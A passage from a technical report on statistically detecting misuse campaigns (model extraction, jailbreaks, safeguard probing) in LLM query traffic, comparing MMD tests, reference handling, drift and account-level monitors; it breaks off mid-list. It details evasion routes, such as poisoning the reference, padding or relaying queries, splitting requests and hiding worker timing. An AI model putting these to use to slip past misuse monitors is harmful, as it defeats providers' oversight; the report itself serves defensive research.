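Attack queries in the reference usually make a per-query detector too cautious, whereas they can make a two-sample test flag nearly everything. Suppose 50 of 1,000 reference queries are attacks, and all 50 score higher than every benign query. At a 2% significance level, the per-query detector flags a new query only if at most 19 reference queries score at least as high. It therefore never flags benign queries, and it catches only about 39% of new attack queries from the same campaign, whereas with a clean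 reference it would catch all of them.

Deleting the top 50 would fix this example. But if the reference was clean, deleting its top 5% raises the false-alarm rate from 2% to about 7%, because unusual benign queries no longer have matches in the reference. MMD has the same problem. If a provider trims a share *t* of a benign reference, the squared MMD between the trimmed reference and a benign window is *t*² times the squared MMD between the kept and removed queries.

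Bashari and colleagues therefore label only a limited number of the highest-scoring items, such as 50, and remove only confirmed outliers. This improved detection in their experiments without the extra false alarms that blind trimming causes. Like the search for extreme scores, this method should work better for jailbreaks than for extraction, because a reviewer who checked the highest scores would find few of the extraction queries. When Liu and colleagues scored queries individually, an extraction query ranked above a benign one 49.5% of the time with DATE, which is no better than guessing, and 70.1% of the time with Mahalanobis distance.

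### Tests that tolerate contamination

If the provider cannot clean the reference, it can use a test that allows for some corrupted data. Schrab and Kim (2024), in *Robust Kernel Hypothesis Testing under Data Corruption*, developed one that keeps its false-alarm guarantee even if an adversary replaces up to *r* samples with anything at all. The provider chooses *r* in advance. The test calculates MMD, without squaring it, and finds the usual permutation threshold *q*. It then rejects only if

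MMD > *q* + 2*r*Δ

where Δ is the most that changing one sample can move the statistic. For a Gaussian kernel and *n* queries in the smaller sample, Δ is at most √2/*n*. Replacing *r* samples can raise the observed MMD by *r*Δ and lower the permutation threshold by *r*Δ, which explains the factor of two.

Suppose both samples contain 1,500 queries and the provider wants to tolerate 5% contamination of the reference, so *r* is 75. The extra margin is then about 0.14. If the reference is clean, a campaign with attacker fraction ρ produces an MMD of ρ × MMD(*P*, *A*), and MMD(*P*, *A*) is at most √2. To exceed the margin, the campaign must therefore make up more than 10% of the window, even if its text differs from benign traffic as much as the kernel can measure.

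Real campaigns are less distinctive. In the earlier example, where two campaign queries have an average similarity of 0.90 and all other pairs 0.40, MMD(*P*, *A*) is about 0.71 and the campaign has to exceed 20% of the window. If 5% of the reference comes from the same campaign, it has to exceed 25%. Sampling noise raises all three figures somewhat. The ordinary test with a clean reference detected 93.7% of windows at the 10% fraction, so the guarantee sacrifices a lot of sensitivity to small campaigns.

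Schrab and Kim tested their method on two samples of 1,000 film reviews each, replacing some of the reviews in one sample with random word counts. The ordinary MMD test rejected as soon as some reviews had been replaced. The tolerant test's rejection rate stayed below 5% while at most *r* reviews were replaced, then rose quickly to 100% past some higher threshold. That threshold was sometimes well above *r*, because the test protects against worse corruption than random words.

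Some of the lost sensitivity is unavoidable. Suppose 5% of the queries in a window are of a type missing from the reference. They could come from a new campaign, or ordinary users may have always sent them and an adversary replaced them in the reference. The provider would see the same data in both cases, so a test that raises no alarm in the second case must also miss the campaign in the first.

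More data does not remove the limit. Schrab and Kim prove that when a fixed share of the samples is corrupted, the smallest difference that any test can reliably detect stays proportional to that share. They also show that while the number of corrupted samples, *r*, is below roughly √*n*, tolerating them raises the smallest detectable difference by at most a constant factor. For 1,500 queries that threshold is about 39, or 2.6% of the sample, and this share shrinks as the window grows.

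Schrab and Kim's guarantee is stricter than a provider needs in one respect. An attacker who can only send queries can add to the logs but cannot delete other users' queries, and so is less powerful than the adversary in the second explanation. Schrab and Kim suggest studying milder kinds of corruption in future work. A test designed for added queries could look only for extra clusters in the window and ignore missing ones. It would still miss a campaign that made up the same share of the reference as of the window.

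### Does it help to keep the reference secret?

An attacker who could read the reference might choose poisoned queries to suit it. A simpler problem, *robust mean testing*, suggests how much this knowledge would help. *The Full Landscape of Robust Mean Testing* (Canonne, Hopkins and colleagues, 2023) considers *n* points in *d* dimensions, drawn from a Gaussian distribution whose mean is either at the origin or at least a distance α from it. An adversary corrupts a share ε of the points, and the test has to decide between the two cases. No test can do this reliably if α is smaller than ε. Query traffic has a matching limit, since a campaign can be reliably detected only if it is larger than the contamination it might be mistaken for.

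A *fixed* (or *oblivious*) adversary chooses the corrupted points before seeing the others, while an *adaptive* adversary sees all the points first. The number of points needed against an adaptive adversary is the larger of √*d*/α² and *d*ε²/α⁴, leaving out constants and logarithmic factors. The formula for a fixed adversary has more terms and sometimes gives a much smaller number. With 768 dimensions (*d*), a shift of 0.1 (α) and 5% corruption (ε), the formulas give about 3,800 points against a fixed adversary and 19,200 against an adaptive one, compared with about 2,800 without corruption. Only the ratios between these numbers mean much, because of the omitted factors. The formulas also assume that the points form a single bell-shaped cloud, which query embeddings do not.

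A campaign's operators are closer to the fixed adversary, since they normally cannot see what other users send. Canonne and colleagues suggest that keeping training data secret could therefore be a partial defence. But their test for the fixed case takes too long to compute on realistic amounts of data. They also give strong evidence that every efficient test needs about as many points against a fixed adversary as against an adaptive one, even if the fixed adversary draws its corrupted points independently from one distribution, as in the mixture model above. So a provider shouldn't expect that keeping its reference secret will let it use smaller windows.

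## How can the reference be updated when benign traffic changes too?

Even a reference without any attack queries goes out of date, because ordinary users change what they ask. A provider can replace old queries with recent ones, but the recent ones may include a campaign that nobody has noticed. Liu and colleagues acknowledge both problems as limitations of their detector. They recommend controlled updates and regular recalibration but did not test either.

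### Why benign traffic drifts

Benign traffic changes when the provider releases a new model or adds a feature such as file uploads, because users then send queries they had no reason to send before. New business customers, news events, school terms and holidays also change the mix of queries. Seasonal changes repeat each year, so a reference from last December may match this December's traffic better than one from October.

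*JailbreaksOverTime* (Piet, Chow and colleagues, 2025) points out that people also ask for different things as they get used to what a model can do. The paper describes how jailbreaks spread when one person posts a prompt that works and many others copy it. Harmless prompts can spread the same way. If a prompt for planning a week of meals becomes popular, thousands of unrelated accounts will send nearly identical queries. This is probably the benign change that looks most like a campaign.

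Drift follows the same law as a diluted attack, with ρ replaced by *d*, the share of benign queries of a kind missing from the reference. Suppose *d* grows from zero by half a percentage point a week, and the new queries differ from the old ones as much as extraction queries typically do. After 20 weeks, *d* is 10%, and the test flags about nine in ten benign windows of 1,500 queries. With windows of 150,000 queries, it reaches the same alarm rate after two weeks. A provider that enlarges its windows to catch smaller campaigns therefore also needs to update its reference more often.

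Leong (2026), in *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers*, tested a similar monitor that compares a safety classifier's scores on recent prompts with a fixed sample of earlier scores. Its statistic is the largest gap between the two samples in the share of scores below any given value. On mixed traffic meant to represent real use, false alarms were 5.4 times as frequent until Leong recalibrated the threshold on similar traffic. The study is a single-author preprint and its shifts were artificial, so the exact factor may not apply elsewhere.

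Outsiders can't easily measure how quickly benign queries drift on a large commercial service. Piet and colleagues wanted to test detectors on providers' own traffic, but privacy restrictions prevented this.

### How jailbreak detectors aged over ten months

Piet and colleagues instead assembled 3,900 jailbreaks and 19,650 benign queries dated February to December 2023. The benign queries are real ones from WildChat, but the jailbreaks are partly simulated. About 3,000 are based on 76 prompts from JailbreakChat, a website where users voted for jailbreaks that worked. The researchers used the votes to estimate how often people would have sent each prompt on a given day. Most of the rest come from online forums and prompt-sharing sites, and nearly all the jailbreaks carry a harmful request that the researchers added at random.

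A small language model was fine-tuned to classify single prompts, using human labels from the first month. Without retraining, the share of jailbreaks it missed rose from 0.2% to 5.5% over the next nine months. With the threshold set for a 0.1% false-positive rate, it caught 95.8% of jailbreaks over the whole period. Weekly retraining on new human labels raised this to 99.7%.

Retraining the classifier every week on its own labels, a method called *self-training*, also reached 99.7%. It worked because jailbreaks changed slowly, so the classifier labelled nearly all of each new week's prompts correctly. Self-training worked much less well when it started with only one week of human labels. The next table gives the detection rates in that case, at a 0.3% false-positive rate.

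| Retraining | With human labels | With the classifier's own labels |
|---|---|---|
| Weekly | 99.8% | 97.3% |
| Monthly | 99.8% | 95.6% |
| Every two months | 99.6% | 95.5% |

A classifier that was never retrained caught 95.5% of jailbreaks, and self-training every two months did not improve on that. At a 1% false-positive rate, self-training lowered the detection rate. Even with weekly updates, the classifier caught 97.5% of jailbreaks, compared with 98.0% without retraining.

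Their second method, *active monitoring*, checks what a prompt does instead of how it is worded. When a model gives a harmful answer, the system separates the jailbreak from the request attached to it. It then tries the jailbreak with ten other harmful requests and counts the different kinds of harm in the answers. At a 1% false-positive rate, this method caught 95.9% of the jailbreaks that had produced harmful answers. For two types of automatically generated jailbreak that were missing from the dataset, it caught 51% and 79% of the successful ones, while the self-trained classifier caught 10% and 14%.

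Both methods evaluate one prompt at a time, and the study mainly measures how jailbreaks change. A two-sample test uses no examples of attacks, so new jailbreaks do not make it outdated in the same way. It becomes outdated only when benign traffic changes, which the study covers in much less detail.

The danger of self-training still applies when a provider adds every unflagged window to its reference, because the provider is relying on its own detector's verdicts. For small campaigns, these verdicts are far less reliable than those of the self-trained classifier, which missed about 0.3% of jailbreaks. MMD missed 41% of windows with 5% extraction queries, and each missed window of 1,500 queries would add 75 attack queries to the reference.

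Active monitoring could help keep jailbreaks out of the reference, but not extraction queries, which usually get harmless answers. Piet and colleagues prepared their benign data by having a model answer the WildChat prompts and examining those that drew toxic answers. They found 54 jailbreaks among nearly 20,000 prompts, or about 0.3%. That is well below the 5% contamination that ruined the test on extraction queries, but this search would not have found extraction queries.

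### Frozen and rolling references

A *frozen reference* is a sample that the provider collects once and keeps. A *rolling reference* is a regularly replaced sample of recent traffic, such as last week's. Leong chose a frozen reference so that the monitor could not adapt to the changes it was supposed to detect, but every benign change since the collection date then counts as a difference. A rolling reference keeps up with benign changes, but it also picks up the campaign's queries.

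Suppose benign traffic does not change. A campaign starts at 1% of queries, grows by one percentage point a week until it reaches 10% in week 10, and then stops. The test responds only to the gap between the campaign's share of the window and its share of the reference. The table shows this gap, in percentage points, when the reference is a frozen sample from before the campaign, the previous week's traffic, or traffic from eight weeks earlier.

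| Week | Campaign's share of traffic | Gap, frozen reference | Gap, last week's traffic | Gap, traffic from eight weeks earlier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 5% | 5 | 1 | 5 |
| 10 | 10% | 10 | 1 | 8 |
| 11 | 0% | 0 | 10 | 3 |
| 18 | 0% | 0 | 0 | 10 |

In the contamination experiment, a one-point gap produced no more alarms than a gap of zero with a clean reference. So a provider that uses last week's traffic as the reference and windows of 1,500 queries would see nothing unusual for ten weeks, even though the campaign would by then supply a tenth of all queries. When the campaign stops, the gap jumps to ten points and the test flags about 94% of benign windows.

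Those false alarms end after a week, once the reference is clean again. But a cautious provider might add only unflagged windows to the reference, and then the false alarms would continue. The test flags nearly all the clean windows, so few of them enter the reference, and the attack queries stay in it until someone intervenes. The same rule also prolongs alarms after a sudden benign change. If a large new customer sets off alarms, its queries never enter the reference, so the alarms continue.

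With larger windows, the campaign has to grow more slowly to stay hidden. A one-point gap is as easy to detect with windows of 150,000 queries as a ten-point gap is with 1,500, so the campaign could grow by only about 0.1 points a week and would need almost two years to reach 10%. But the test would also flag any comparable benign change that moved much faster than that.

### How the options compare

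| Reference | What the test catches | What it misses | Main source of false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen | Campaigns that began after collection, sudden or gradual | Campaigns with the same share as in the reference | All benign drift since collection |
| Last week's traffic | Sudden campaigns, for about a week | Gradual growth | Sudden benign changes and campaigns that have just ended |
| Traffic from eight weeks earlier | Sudden campaigns, for about eight weeks, and fairly fast growth | Very slow growth | Eight weeks of drift and campaigns that have ended |
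| Current traffic from vetted accounts | Sudden and gradual campaigns in other accounts | Campaigns that also run through vetted accounts | Changes that affect only other users |
| Separate references by product or language | Changes within a group | Changes only in the size of groups | Drift within a group |

The provider can delay the reference, so that current traffic is compared with traffic from several weeks earlier. This gives the provider more time to discover a campaign before its queries enter the reference. It also increases the measured difference when a campaign is growing, but benign traffic has more time to change as well. If both change steadily in one direction, both differences are eight times as large with an eight-week delay as with a one-week delay. The campaign is then easier to distinguish from random noise but no easier to distinguish from benign drift. The delay helps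 more when benign changes are temporary, because many of them will have cancelled out after eight weeks.

A delayed reference also produces late false alarms. In the example, the gap peaks again in week 18, eight weeks after the campaign reached its highest share. An analyst who investigates that week's traffic will find nothing wrong.

A provider can test each window against both a frozen and a rolling reference to learn how traffic has changed. If both tests raise an alarm, the traffic has probably changed suddenly. If only the frozen-reference test does, the change has been gradual, as in week 10 of the example. If only the rolling-reference test does, recent traffic was unusual and has returned to its earlier pattern, as in week 11, and the provider should check last week's queries for a campaign.

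Neither pattern distinguishes gradual drift from a gradual campaign. After enough drift, the test against the frozen reference raises an alarm on almost every window and is no longer informative. Someone then has to review what has changed and collect a new reference. Running two tests also requires a stricter threshold for each.

The provider can compare current public traffic with current traffic from accounts whose owners it has verified. If a tax reform makes everyone ask more about tax, both samples shift together and the test statistic changes little. Verified users still differ from the public, so the provider would first measure the usual difference between the two samples' mean embeddings and subtract it. This correction works only while that difference stays the same. A feature that is popular with students but not with businesses would still look like an attack.

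A provider can keep a separate reference for each group of queries, such as those in each language. Suppose a launch in Japan raises the share of Japanese queries from 5% to 10%. Against a single reference, this could look like a 5% campaign. If the provider compares Japanese queries only with earlier Japanese queries, the increase doesn't affect the test. But some campaigns, perhaps including Moonshot's relayed questions, consist of little more than such an increase, and a provider using separate references could miss them. It would therefore also have to monitor the size of each group.

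The provider can recalibrate the threshold to allow for drift instead of replacing the reference. If the reference is eight weeks old, the provider can score past benign windows against references that were eight weeks old at the time, then set the threshold from those scores, which reflect the usual amount of drift over eight weeks. Liu and colleagues recommend a similar approach, with regular comparisons between benign batches and checks on recent held-out traffic.

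This keeps false alarms near the intended rate as long as drift is no faster than before, but it makes campaigns smaller than the usual drift harder to detect. A year of logs contains only six separate eight-week periods, too few to estimate how large unusual drift can be. If a slow campaign ran through those periods, the provider would mistake its growth for ordinary drift and set the threshold too high.

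### Tests that tolerate some change

The provider can also use a test that tolerates some difference between the two distributions. Like the betting test with a tolerance, *distribution closeness testing* has the null hypothesis that the distance between them is at most ε. Zhou, Peng and colleagues (2025) explain in *Are Two Datasets Close Enough With Statistical Significance?* that failing to reject this hypothesis means "within tolerance", not "identical".

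A permutation test cannot supply the threshold when the null hypothesis lets the distributions differ by up to a tolerance ε. The shuffled values would be too low, so the test would flag differences that the provider meant to accept. Zhou, Peng and colleagues instead use the fact that when the true distance is ε, its estimates roughly follow a bell curve centered on ε. For a 5% false-alarm rate, they set the threshold 1.64 standard deviations above ε. This calculation assumes that the queries are independent.

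Their method also rescales MMD, because they found that two pairs of distributions can have the same MMD even when one pair is easier to tell apart. The easier pair is usually the one with more similarity within each distribution. Their measure, NAMMD, therefore divides squared MMD by 4*K* minus the average similarity within each distribution, where *K* is the kernel's largest value. This division would change little for a diluted campaign. In the earlier example with average similarities of 0.40 and 0.90, a 5% campaign changes the divisor by less than 0.1%. The rescaling matters more for a single account that sends only one template.

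With a tolerance of ε, a larger window makes false alarms rarer instead of more common, as long as drift stays below ε. But drift away from a frozen reference can accumulate until it exceeds any fixed ε. A rolling reference with a tolerance would still miss the campaign that grows by one point a week.

The tolerance also applies to attacks. If ε allows a five-point change, an equally distinctive campaign can supply up to 5% of queries without exceeding it, however large the window. Drift may already use up part of the tolerance. If drift and the campaign move the mean embedding in perpendicular directions, their squared distances add, so three points of drift and a four-point campaign together reach the five-point limit.

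One way to choose the tolerance ε is to measure a change known to be acceptable. Zhou, Peng and colleagues suggest using the distance between a known pair of distributions. Richter and colleagues did this in their toxicity tests on fine-tuned models. They set ε to the distance between the original model's answers and its answers under different sampling settings, which control how randomly it picks words. With this ε, the test detected all five fine-tuned models, but detection fell as they raised ε towards each model's actual distance from the original. For query traffic, ε can be set to the distance between two ordinary periods, but only if neither contained a growing campaign.

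The experiments with images show how a tolerance for harmless change might work in batch detection. In the appendix to the USAD paper, Zhou and colleagues tested their two statistics on CIFAR-10.1, a set of unaltered photographs that represented a harmless change from CIFAR-10. Each window held 50 images and each reference 100. The variance discrepancy flagged 9.75% of the harmless windows and the noise-based statistic flagged 7.77%, while both detected every window of adversarial images. Zhou and colleagues then raised the thresholds until each statistic flagged only 1% of the CIFAR-10.1 windows. The variance discrepancy still detected 99.93% of the adversarial windows, and the noise-based statistic 99.57%.

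These results are encouraging but come from an easy case. The researchers set the thresholds using the same harmless change on which they measured false alarms, whereas a provider must allow for changes it has not yet seen. The adversarial images were also not mixed with clean ones. A campaign that makes up 5% of query traffic may shift the window no more than a holiday does, in which case no threshold on distance alone can separate the two.

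### Looking only for harmful change

Another kind of test ignores harmless changes, however large they are. The outlier-score method in *Test for non-negligible adverse shifts* does this and lets the user define what counts as worse. If a provider used the scores from its jailbreak classifier, a rise in suspicious prompts would affect the result, but a rise in recipe requests would not.

Related methods try to detect changes that make a model less accurate, without needing correct answers for the new data. *Reliably Detecting Model Failures in Deployment Without Labels* (2025) introduces a monitor called D3M and proves that, with enough data, its false-alarm rate stays close to the chosen level when a shift does not harm accuracy. *Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels* (2024) uses a second model to estimate where the first one makes mistakes. These estimates were poor, explaining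 less than 30% of the variation in errors, but the researchers still found thresholds at which fewer than 20% of the predictions flagged as errors were actually correct on the original data. On new data, this share was almost always below 25%, though it sometimes reached 40%. The method found between 40% and 90% of the real errors, depending on how good the estimates were.

For query traffic, the provider needs a score that measures misuse rather than accuracy, such as the output of a jailbreak classifier. The classifier may also need updating as jailbreaks change. Neither a misuse score nor an accuracy score would detect extraction queries that look ordinary and get correct answers.

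## Can attackers shape their queries to pass the test?

An attacker who doesn't tamper with the reference can still try to make the campaign's queries resemble ordinary ones. By the dilution law, a window's squared MMD is ρ² MMD²(*P*, *A*). Mixing in other traffic lowers ρ, while disguising the queries lowers MMD(*P*, *A*), the distance between attack queries and benign ones. If a disguise halves that distance, a campaign that supplies 10% of the window becomes about as hard to detect as an undisguised one that supplies 5%.

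Disguising queries helps an attacker only if the queries still serve their purpose, so an evaluation has to measure what the attacker gets as well as the detection rate. Few evaluations measure both. *Do Defenses Against LLM Extraction Work Across Attacks?* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) includes the MMD test in a benchmark of ten defences, but its adaptive attackers rewrite the model's answers after collecting them and leave the queries unchanged.

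### What blending in cost in two extraction studies

Liu and colleagues tested adaptive attackers on one of their fourteen pairs, in which an attacker uses MeaeQ queries to copy a model that rates film reviews as positive or negative. They made two adapted query sets, choosing the queries in both partly for their closeness to benign traffic.

| Query set | Detected at 5% | Detected at 10% and above | Accuracy of the copy | Agreement with the original model |
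|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 84% | 100% | 76.4% | 78.3% |
| Adapted (regularised) | 70% | 100% | 67.4% | 70.1% |
| Adapted (projection) | 78% | 100% | 67.1% | 70.9% |

Guessing would give an accuracy of about 50%, so the attacker lost about a third of the copy's gain over guessing. The test still caught most of the windows. This suggests that the queries that look most ordinary are less useful for training the copy.

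The evidence for this is limited. If each detection rate comes from a single run of 50 windows, 84% and 78% correspond to 42 and 39 windows, and chance could easily produce that difference. Neither adapted set escaped detection, so the experiment doesn't show what attackers would have to give up to avoid it. Liu and colleagues call their evaluation "representative rather than exhaustive" and expect that stronger attackers could do better.

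The choice of task also matters. MeaeQ takes its queries from Wikipedia, while the benign queries in this pair are film reviews, which the copy must learn to rate. The queries most like the benign ones should therefore be among the most useful, and the lost accuracy may only reflect a shortage of suitable text on Wikipedia.

On a general-purpose service, by contrast, any one skill accounts for little of the traffic. *The Limits of Query Monitoring against Distributed Model Extraction* (Khilar, 2026) studied this case with real chatbot conversations from WildChat, treating each IP address as an account. Khilar inserted campaigns of 50 accounts into weekly windows of at most 364 accounts, with each campaign account sending as many queries as a typical user. He compared the MMD test with his own "two-scale" test, which looks for a group of accounts that concentrate on one topic without sending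 near-duplicates. He set both thresholds using past weeks to give a 1% false alarm rate.

| Queries in the campaign | Detected by MMD | Detected by the two-scale test |
|---|---|---|
| Generated maths questions | 60% | 93% |
| Generated coding tasks | 32% | 62% |
| Generated instructions on many topics | 1% | 1% |
| Real user prompts on one narrow topic | 27% | 12% |
| Random real user prompts | 1% | 1% |
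| None (false alarms) | 11.6% | 0.7% |

Campaigns on many topics passed without any adaptation, even though the attacker controlled at least 14% of the accounts. Real user prompts also went undetected in most weeks, even when they all came from one narrow topic. But in a separate comparison, the two-scale test caught human-written maths questions in 94% of weeks and generated ones in 79%.

To measure how much evasion reduces what an attacker gains, Khilar trained a small model on the answers to 3,000 queries from each kind of campaign and tested it on school maths problems. The campaigns that evaded every detector gave at most 42% of the improvement from a detectable campaign. He used one testbed and two random seeds, and the small model lacked the skill to begin with. An attacker might also make up some of the loss by sending more queries.

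Padding each account's extraction queries with natural prompts cut the two-scale test's detection rate from 85% to between 21% and 24%. Padded accounts deviate less from benign traffic, but accounts in the same campaign still deviate in the same direction, so Khilar's revised detector looks for that shared direction and ignores the size of each deviation. It caught padded campaigns in 50% to 96% of the weeks in a later period that he had not used to design it. However, when the campaign controlled 2.5% of accounts or fewer, he found no detector that was sensitive without raising too many false alarms.

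Khilar also derives a limit on how much a well-disguised campaign can collect. Suppose a share *p* of ordinary queries would be useful to the attacker. A campaign of *n* queries can include *pn* useful ones without standing out at all. Beyond that, it can add only about

√(2*p*(1 − *p*)*n* ln(1/α))

before the best possible test, with false-alarm rate α, would detect it. In his data *p* was 1.48%. Over twelve weeks, 50 accounts sending 1,640 queries a week in total could include about 291 useful queries at the ordinary rate and only about 51 more. Quadrupling the number of queries only doubles this excess.

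The limit holds only if the provider knows which accounts to watch. If the provider doesn't, an attacker can collect more. The limit also protects a service only when *p* is small. On a service that only rates film reviews, nearly every ordinary query is useful to an attacker, who therefore doesn't need to send a larger share of useful queries than ordinary users do.

### Is a batch harder to disguise than a single query?

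A batch test also responds to repetition across queries. To pass it, attackers have to vary their queries in the same way that ordinary traffic varies, and any small difference that remains becomes easier to detect as the window grows.

Zhou and colleagues make this claim for adversarial images. They altered images to fool the classifier while keeping the detector's statistic low, using a separate attack for each statistic. Every image in the window was adversarial.

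| Images in the window | Variance discrepancy | Noise-based statistic | Both combined (USAD) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10, ordinary attack | 100% | 49% | 100% |
| 10, adaptive attack | 19% | 39% | 82% |
| 20, adaptive attack | 33% | 71% | 99.8% |
| 50, adaptive attack | 61% | 91% | 100% |

With ten images, the adaptive attack nearly defeated the variance discrepancy, but the combined test still caught 82% of windows, and with 30 images it caught every window. Zhou and colleagues suggest that an attacker can control the spread of the images fairly easily, but has more trouble making them stable under random noise without making them less effective at fooling the classifier.

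A different adaptive attack in their appendix did much better. It optimised each image to fool the classifier and evade the detector while changing the picture as little as possible. USAD then caught only 44.8% of windows with 50 images, while a detector that judged images one at a time caught none. Batches were again harder to disguise than single images in this comparison, but 50 images were no longer enough for reliable detection, and the comparison included no larger windows.

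Researchers have evaded earlier statistical detectors of adversarial images by designing attacks specifically against them, so good results against one adaptive attack are weak evidence that a test will withstand another.

For query traffic, the advantage of testing in batches also depends on drift. A campaign doesn't have to match benign traffic perfectly to pass the test if it differs from the reference by less than users' queries change from one week to the next.

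### Training the kernel against adaptive attackers

A provider can prepare for adaptive attackers by training the kernel on disguised data. *Adversarial Attack and Defense for Non-Parametric Two-Sample Tests* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) describes an attack on tests without this training. It makes small changes to every point in one sample to lower the statistics of six tests at once. On 500 small photographs from CIFAR-10, the attack cut the detection rate of a test with a learned kernel from 100% to 19%. Rejecting whenever any of the six tests rejected raised the rate only to 43%, and this rule also produces more false alarms.

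They then trained a kernel by alternating two steps. The first altered the training data to make the two samples as hard as possible for the current kernel to distinguish, and the second adjusted the kernel to separate them again. The table compares this kernel with one trained in the usual way. The attack on the new kernel differed slightly, because it had to target that kernel as well as the other six tests.

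| Data | Usual kernel, no attack | Usual kernel, attacked | Adversarially trained kernel, no attack | Adversarially trained kernel, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 100% | 9% | 100% | 98% |
| Photographs (CIFAR-10) | 100% | 19% | 100% | 91% |
| Simulated clusters (Blob) | 100% | 13% | 100% | 19% |
| Particle physics (Higgs) | 100% | 3% | 53% | 23% |
| Simulated high-dimensional data (HDGM) | 100% | 26% | 61% | 0% |

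The defence worked very well on both image datasets and poorly on the others. On the last two, it also weakened the test when there was no attack. Xu and colleagues suspect that they had too little training data and that the altered samples were too hard to learn from.

None of the five datasets contains text. An attacker can change a pixel slightly but changes a prompt by whole words, so a defence for query traffic would need its own definition of a small change. The provider would also need examples of campaigns to train on, which the standard MMD test does not require.

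### What no test can detect

If attack queries have the same distribution as benign queries in the chosen representation, any test that uses only this representation raises an alarm as often during a campaign as without one. A larger window, a better kernel or adversarial training cannot change that.

An attacker can limit detection by imitating just one group of benign users. Khilar proves that if a benign group that behaves exactly like the campaign appears in a share π of weeks, a test with false-alarm rate α can detect the campaign at most α/π of the time. With α at 1% and π at 5%, the detection rate cannot exceed 20%. Innocent users running a standard set of maths problems may be such a group. When Khilar simulated them using three or ten accounts, the two-scale test raised an alarm in about 80% of weeks, as often as it did for extraction. A provider that raised the threshold to spare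 these users would miss extraction campaigns that look like them.

A test can miss a campaign because the campaign's queries are the same as ordinary ones, or because the representation leaves out what makes them different. A better representation helps only in the second case. For example, using a classifier's features helped Gao and colleagues detect adversarial images.

### Which campaigns can match benign traffic?

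Extraction can come closest to passing the test, because an ordinary question can have an answer worth copying. Relayed requests such as Moonshot's come from real users, and Khilar concludes that monitoring queries alone may never detect them. *MISLEADER* (2025) describes a defence that does not assume extraction queries differ from benign ones, on the grounds that telling them apart can become "unreliable or infeasible". But an attacker who relays other people's questions cannot choose what to ask. One who wants to copy a rare skill or the model's hidden reasoning has to send queries that few ordinary users send, as Alibaba did with its fixed instruction.

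A jailbreak has to convey a forbidden request to the model. It may pass a test that uses a general-purpose embedding that mainly reflects topic and style, but it should be harder to hide in a representation that captures what the prompt asks for. Splitting the request into harmless parts, as the unit in northern Yemen did, makes the queries look more like ordinary ones, but the parts may still share a subject that few other users ask about.

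Someone probing the safeguards needs some queries that score as borderline, because prompts that always get through do not show where the limits are. A large probing campaign should therefore stand out if the representation includes the safeguards' scores. But probing may need only a few queries, and these could go undetected among the rest of the traffic even if the attacker does not disguise them.

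These arguments about jailbreaks and probing are inferences, since the adaptive experiments above used extraction queries, images and numerical data.

### Does a secret, varied or internal representation help?

Xu and colleagues used the handwritten digits to test whether secrecy helps the defender. The attacker knew which kinds of test the defender used but not the trained kernels or the training data, so it prepared the attack against substitute tests. The learned-kernel test then detected 56% of differences, compared with 9% when the attacker knew everything. Secrecy helped the Gaussian-kernel test much less, raising detection from 10% to 15%, probably because the bandwidth is the only part of a Gaussian kernel that the defender can keep secret.

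A provider could also switch between embedding models or use several at once, so that queries adapted to one might stand out in another. Liu and colleagues compared five embedding models, but only with unadapted queries, so their results do not show whether queries adapted to one model would also pass the test with another. The adaptation would probably still work to some extent, because all five models place sentences with similar meanings close together.

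The model's own hidden states are more likely to capture what a jailbreak asks for, since the model has to process the request to answer it. Outsiders cannot read these states on a commercial service. They are not a complete solution, though, because USAD used the attacked classifier's internal features and still missed more than half of the windows in the harder image experiment. Neither secrecy nor hidden states would help when attackers relay questions from real users, because those queries are ordinary.

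## How does a two-sample test compare with other detectors, and what should follow an alarm?

Questions relayed from real users may look ordinary, but the accounts that send them still need payment details, a network connection and software. A provider can look for links between accounts in these details instead of examining the text. It can also store each account's most suspicious prompts, or group similar prompts from different accounts.

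### Payment, network and timing links

In its February post, Anthropic described synchronised traffic from DeepSeek's accounts, which shared payment methods. The coordinated timing suggested that software was spreading the work among the accounts. Anthropic used request metadata to trace them to specific researchers at the company. Payment and metadata links identify accounts directly, which a two-sample test on mixed traffic cannot do, and they remain useful when ordinary users change what they ask.

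Attackers can avoid some of these links. Moonshot used several types of account and several routes to the model, which Anthropic says made the campaign harder to recognise as one operation. Innocent accounts can also be linked, for example when students share a campus network or a company pays for fifty employees with one card.

Timing may be harder to disguise. *Fingerprinting the Dispatchers behind Distributed Model Extraction* (Khilar, 2026) uses only the times when each request arrived and its answer finished. Suppose eight copies of a program take turns using 40 accounts, and each copy waits for an answer before sending its next request. At most eight accounts are then busy at once, and that number hardly changes, whereas it would rise and fall much more with 40 independent users. Khilar divides the variance of the number of busy accounts by the sum of the accounts' individual variances.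 The ratio is about 1 for independent accounts and lower for accounts that take turns.

The method works best when another detector has already flagged a few accounts. Given 20% of a group's accounts and 20 minutes of traffic, it ranked the other members above unrelated accounts in 92% to 100% of comparisons. This held for four kinds of account pool, on a live test system and on a production log with up to 3,069 real accounts. When Khilar searched the production log for planted groups without any starting accounts, the method failed. It also has no timing pattern to detect when software gives each worker its own account, although this setup can slow a campaign considerably when usage limits are tight.

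One of the four pools simulated a legitimate company that splits a single job across several of its own accounts, and its timing looked exactly like a campaign's. Timing can show that accounts share software, but someone still has to find out what the software is for.

### Memory for each account

*Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse* (Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues, 2025) studies users who split a harmful task into harmless-looking questions. Its monitor keeps up to 30 prompts with the highest harm scores from each user's whole history, and a language model reads them together to decide whether the user is harmful. If the monitor kept only the most recent prompts, a user could push the revealing ones out of view by adding harmless ones.

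With this memory, the larger of two models ranked harmful users above benign ones 86% of the time, compared with 71% without it. The smaller model improved only from 76% to 79%. Mixing in many benign queries still raised the false-positive rate considerably.

The method assumes that the provider can trace each query to the user who sent it. If a campaign sends four queries from each account, as in the July spike on OpenAI's models, the memory for each account holds only those four.

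Older per-account detectors don't work well on text. When Liu and colleagues tested PRADA and SEAT, neither could tell attackers from benign users. PRADA, run on whole accounts as its designers intended for image models, flagged 51.6% of benign users and 49.0% of attackers. SEAT flagged 14.3% of benign users and 15.0% of attackers.

### Clustering across accounts

Brown, Bhargav and colleagues (2026), in *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks*, built a monitor that compares requests from different accounts as they arrive. It was designed for AI agents, which are language models that carry out tasks in many steps, and for cyberattacks split among accounts. It processes each request as follows:

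1. A single-query classifier gives the request a suspicion score from 0 to 1.
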